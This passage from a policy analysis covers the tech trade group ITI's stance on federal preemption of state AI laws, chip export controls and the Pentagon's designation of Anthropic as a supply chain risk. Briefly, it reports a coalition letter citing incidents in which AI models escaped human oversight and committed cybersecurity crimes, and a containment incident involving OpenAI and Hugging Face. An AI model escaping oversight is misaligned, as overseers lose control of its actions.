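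But the draft would have given CAISI a larger role than Flynn described. CAISI would have licensed the private auditors, received their findings and collected incident reports. Flynn asked for a better-funded body that tests models and writes standards. Such a body could find a dangerous capability but could not make the developer address it. The draft was also weak from ITI's point of view because CAISI's powers and the preemption of state laws would both have expired after three years.

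### The case for a federal floor

The main alternative to ITI's position is a set of binding federal minimum standards. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote to the Senate's leaders with a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards, independent auditors to check the models, and states to keep the right to go further.

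They cited as evidence a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and, in the letter's words, even committed "cybersecurity crimes". They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, which directly challenges ITI's reliance on voluntary frameworks. The incidents show that the developers' existing precautions weren't enough, though not that a particular binding standard would have prevented them.

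The letter also objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, as critics of the House draft already had. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would turn "the current floor" into "a federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond to new harms just as the technology was changing fastest. He noted that state lawmakers had acted as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

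Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyzed a similar proposal from OpenAI, an ITI member, and warned that if preemption starts at once, state protections may disappear before the federal system is working. Under the House draft, CAISI would first have had to license auditors and build a reporting system. Congress could avoid such a gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect.

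The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. In a separate paper, *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts narrow preemption on the condition that Congress first sets up a strong federal system. Preemption would cover areas tied to national security, namely cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. States could still legislate in other areas, and complying with the federal rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law. ITI's October 2025 filing asked for a risk-based standard that displaces state regulation, but did not include Carson's condition.

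Supporters of preemption reply that AI crosses state borders. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection shouldn't depend on a person's "zip code". This argument is stronger than the one about paperwork. If California's law works as a national standard, as the Fortune commentary argues, people in other states live under rules made by legislators they can't vote for. But a federal floor would also protect people in every state, so supporters of preemption need a further argument to show that California shouldn't be allowed to add to it.

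Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, told FedScoop that 50 different laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China while doing little for consumers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a Cato Institute analysis of a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, similarly argues that a patchwork of state laws has been costly and self-defeating for other digital technologies. For frontier models, the claim is still mostly a prediction. New York's law hasn't yet taken effect and the Illinois audits are more than a year away, so there is little evidence of what complying with several laws at once will cost.

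### ITI's December framework and the new Congress

The politics have moved away from preemption since June. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected the House draft the day it came out as inadequate to "the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its opposition matters more now that Democrats are gaining power. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the draft, was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

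Congress has not passed the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, none of which would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act also lacks the binding federal safety standards that supporters of a federal floor want. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. Another trade association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, was still arguing for a single set of rules.

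ITI released its own proposal on 7 December, calling it a "unified regulatory approach" from the technology industry. The timing makes sense because bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass expire in early January, and their sponsors have to start again.

In 2023, Oxman advised against regulating whole classes of technology. The proposal departs from that advice because it covers frontier models, a class defined by what the models can do rather than by how they are used. In 2024, ITI addressed its recommendations on testing frontier models to companies. It is now offering Congress a regulatory approach designed for these models.

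The size of this concession depends on whether developers would face enforceable duties and whether CAISI or another agency could act on bad test results. "Unified" is consistent with Oxman's call for preemption, but it could also describe a federal minimum that every developer has to meet. Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so ITI will need votes from a party whose House AI commission rejected the last bipartisan draft that included preemption.

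## Chip export controls and the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

ITI needs Congress to displace state laws, but executive departments already have wide powers over who may buy American AI chips and whose software the military uses. Oxman wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about chip exports in January 2025 and to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Anthropic in March 2026.

### A worldwide licence for AI chips

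The letter to Raimondo concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was about to issue in the last days of the Biden administration. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The new rule required a licence to export them to any country and also covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to the law firm Covington, BIS sorted countries into three groups.

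| Group | Countries | How BIS would treat chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for most companies based there |
| Tier 2 | All countries not in the other groups, such as India and Brazil | Approval as a rule until the country reached its cap, then refusal |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Refusal as a rule |

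BIS set the caps in units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each Tier 2 country could have 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS could as much as double the cap if the country's government promised to protect the chips.

A Brazilian university that wanted 1,000 H100s could have bought them without a licence, because small orders (up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer) didn't count towards the country's cap. A Brazilian company that wanted 60,000 would have exceeded the whole cap, so it would have had to either wait for Brazil to reach an agreement with Washington or pass a security review to become a "validated end user" with a separate allowance. Large American cloud companies could seek a broader version of that status, which let them build data centres in most of the world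 but limited how they spread their computing power between regions.

Oxman sent his letter on 7 January 2025. According to Reuters' *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*, he criticised the administration's "insistence" on publishing such a complex rule just before President Trump took office. ITI argued that the rule would arbitrarily limit American companies' foreign sales and cede the global market to competitors. It asked the administration to issue a proposed rule instead, which would have let companies comment before anything took effect.

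BIS went ahead with the rule anyway. It took effect on 13 January, though companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS accepted comments until the same day, so it had no time to act on those filed near the deadline before companies had to comply.

On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it. ITI got the result it wanted, but the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oracle had attacked the rule in the same week as Oxman. The change of president probably mattered more than any of their objections. Since companies never had to comply, nobody knows whether the caps would have pushed buyers towards Chinese chips.

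### The controls ITI would accept

ITI doesn't oppose export controls in general. In his June 2026 testimony, Flynn asked for controls that the United States and its allies agree on. His main example was chipmaking equipment. American companies lead in much of it, but competitors in allied countries face looser rules and can sell to Chinese companies that BIS has blacklisted. Flynn said that China uses allied lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to produce AI chips and to develop more advanced machines of its own.

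Flynn also wanted Congress to leave the details to BIS, because legislators can't foresee how the technology will change and shouldn't fix limits in statute for years. ITI's members benefited from this flexibility when a new administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months without a vote in Congress. But the same flexibility had allowed BIS to issue the rule. Leaving the details to BIS therefore fits poorly with his other request, that companies get "clarity and certainty".

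ITI supported increasing BIS's budget by $215 million, or 90 per cent, for fiscal year 2027, and backed five House bills to strengthen the agency. A larger BIS could process licences faster for exporters and investigate more smuggling, as supporters of strict controls want. ITI also asked Congress to write the American AI Exports Program into law. The Commerce Department runs this programme to promote American AI technology abroad, so that fewer countries adopt Chinese systems.

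Flynn objected to the tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act. He accepted that a company may have good commercial reasons to verify where its chips are, but argued that a government mandate would make foreign customers think Washington controls the technology they buy. He pointed out that fear of an American "kill switch" had already led the EU to consider a proposal to assess its reliance on foreign cloud services.

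That fear is real, but Flynn himself called allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded". He also didn't claim that tracking would fail to catch smugglers.

Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Flynn did not mention the bill, but it is the kind of law he was arguing against, because Congress would have set the terms of sale for one technology.

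### Foreign sales against a Chinese shortage

In arguing for open markets, ITI says that companies spend much of their foreign revenue on research and factories in the United States, so lost sales abroad slow innovation at home. It also says that when the United States restricts a product alone, foreign producers take the customers, so American companies lose money without depriving China of anything.

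Flynn's figure for the first part, that three-quarters of US chip sales are made abroad, covers every kind of chip and every foreign market. It doesn't show how much research would suffer if only China, or only a few countries, couldn't buy the most advanced AI chips. The loss also depends on whether chipmakers can sell those chips to someone else. If American and allied buyers want more than the factories can produce, chipmakers lose little revenue when a sale to China is blocked.

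The second part is convincing for chipmaking equipment, where allied companies sell comparable machines, but weaker for the best AI chips. US controls also cover chips made abroad with certain American technology, as Covington explains, so a manufacturer in an allied country can't simply take over Nvidia's Chinese customers. The competitors that could are mostly Chinese, and they have to make their chips without the best equipment.

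Supporters of controls want to preserve this shortage. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) covered an April hearing of the House committee on China, where Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress to keep the controls and "close the loopholes". He compared selling China cutting-edge AI chips to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the race to the moon.

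Some critics say export controls drove China to build its own chip industry. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, responds that Xi Jinping's push for self-reliance came before nearly all of the controls. This timing shows that the controls didn't start the push, but they may have strengthened it by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

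The evidence on smuggling is better. FDD Action cites US indictments and reporting that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* cites reporting that the developers of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trained it on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly in China. Both groups want tighter controls and rely on other people's reporting, but both cases suggest that Chinese developers have used restricted chips.

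The smuggling cases show that some chips get through despite the controls, and that Chinese developers still wanted American chips badly enough to evade the law. They would have had little reason to do so if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. The cases don't show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because a lab that trains a strong model on smuggled chips may have lost months or almost no time. They also don't show whether American companies would do more research if they could sell freely to China.

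ITI and its opponents agree on some remedies. The Foundation for American Innovation also complains that American and allied equipment controls don't match, and FDD Action lists enforcement capacity among the remaining gaps. ITI's position is hardest to defend on chip tracking, because even a bigger BIS would have to find the diverted chips, and the smuggling cases are the best argument for a law that would help it do so.

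### Oxman's letter to Hegseth

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US government feared that its supplier might cut it off, much as foreign customers fear a kill switch.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes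 possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

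Oxman wrote to Hegseth on 4 March. According to Freifeld's Reuters report, the letter did not name Anthropic and referred only to a designation made "in response to a procurement dispute". Oxman argued that the power to make such designations exists for "genuine emergencies" and that governments typically reserve it for foreign adversaries. He proposed that the Pentagon keep negotiating or choose another supplier through normal channels. If it suspected a real security risk, he said, it should work through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body Congress created to assess such risks. He also warned that removing one company's technology from other companies' products would be "a complex endeavor".

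The Pentagon told Reuters that it would reply "as appropriate". TechNet and three other associations made a similar appeal without ITI. They also did not name Anthropic, referring only to "a major domestic AI firm". Leaving out the name made it easier to avoid taking a side on Anthropic's two restrictions.

Oxman was right about past practice. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* found no public record of the Pentagon designating any company under section 3252, the defence procurement law that Hegseth appeared to be using. The law defines supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". It allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from contracts for its most sensitive systems, but not to forbid contractors from dealing with the supplier elsewhere.

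But Hegseth also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and had made his formal determination on 3 March, the day before Oxman wrote. That date comes from the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to the opinion, Anthropic received the notice by email on 4 March, a day earlier than the date ITI and its allies later gave the court. Either way, Oxman's letter could only have persuaded Hegseth to reverse his decision.

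### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He cited Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses of Claude and its ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and that the questions raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

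Lin wrote that during the litigation the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

The best argument for Hegseth is that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how to fight a war, and most people would agree with that. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, said in a statement from the institute that a company embedded in military systems can't reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". He filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court. But this argument is a reason to buy from someone else, as Oxman had suggested, and Amodei had repeatedly offered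 to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. To justify the designation, the Pentagon needed to show that Anthropic's products were a security risk.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority over designations under the 2018 law. ITI and three other associations supported Anthropic there in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April. They went further than Oxman's letter by naming Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's security reasons "plainly pretextual" and agreeing that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech.

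The brief also explained that removing Claude would be hard because companies use it to write code that goes into other products, and a contractor often can't tell which lines Claude helped to write. The associations argued that the Pentagon had in effect banned Anthropic from all of its procurement without consulting the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which the 2018 law requires for such a broad order. They added that the Pentagon was calling Anthropic an urgent threat while ordering it to keep supplying Claude for six months.

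The California court ruled first, on 27 August. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and violated section 3252. She set aside the designation under that law but wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract after the designation.

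On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The wording of the two laws largely explains the different results on the designations. As Bot Mutiny describes the opinion, the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On that reading, Oxman's point about foreign adversaries describes how governments have used these powers, not a legal limit on them.

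The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was because of Anthropic's criticism, while the majority in Washington found that it was because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The majority also rejected ITI's argument about procedure. It held that any lack of advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and Hegseth had rejected it in June. It was also unpersuaded by the difficulty of tracing Claude through other products, and accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" because investigating every contractor's use of Claude would be slow, costly and uncertain.

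Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a company's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That risk is the most serious consequence for ITI's members, because every developer shapes its models through training, and the majority's reasoning could therefore apply to any developer that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential.

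The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
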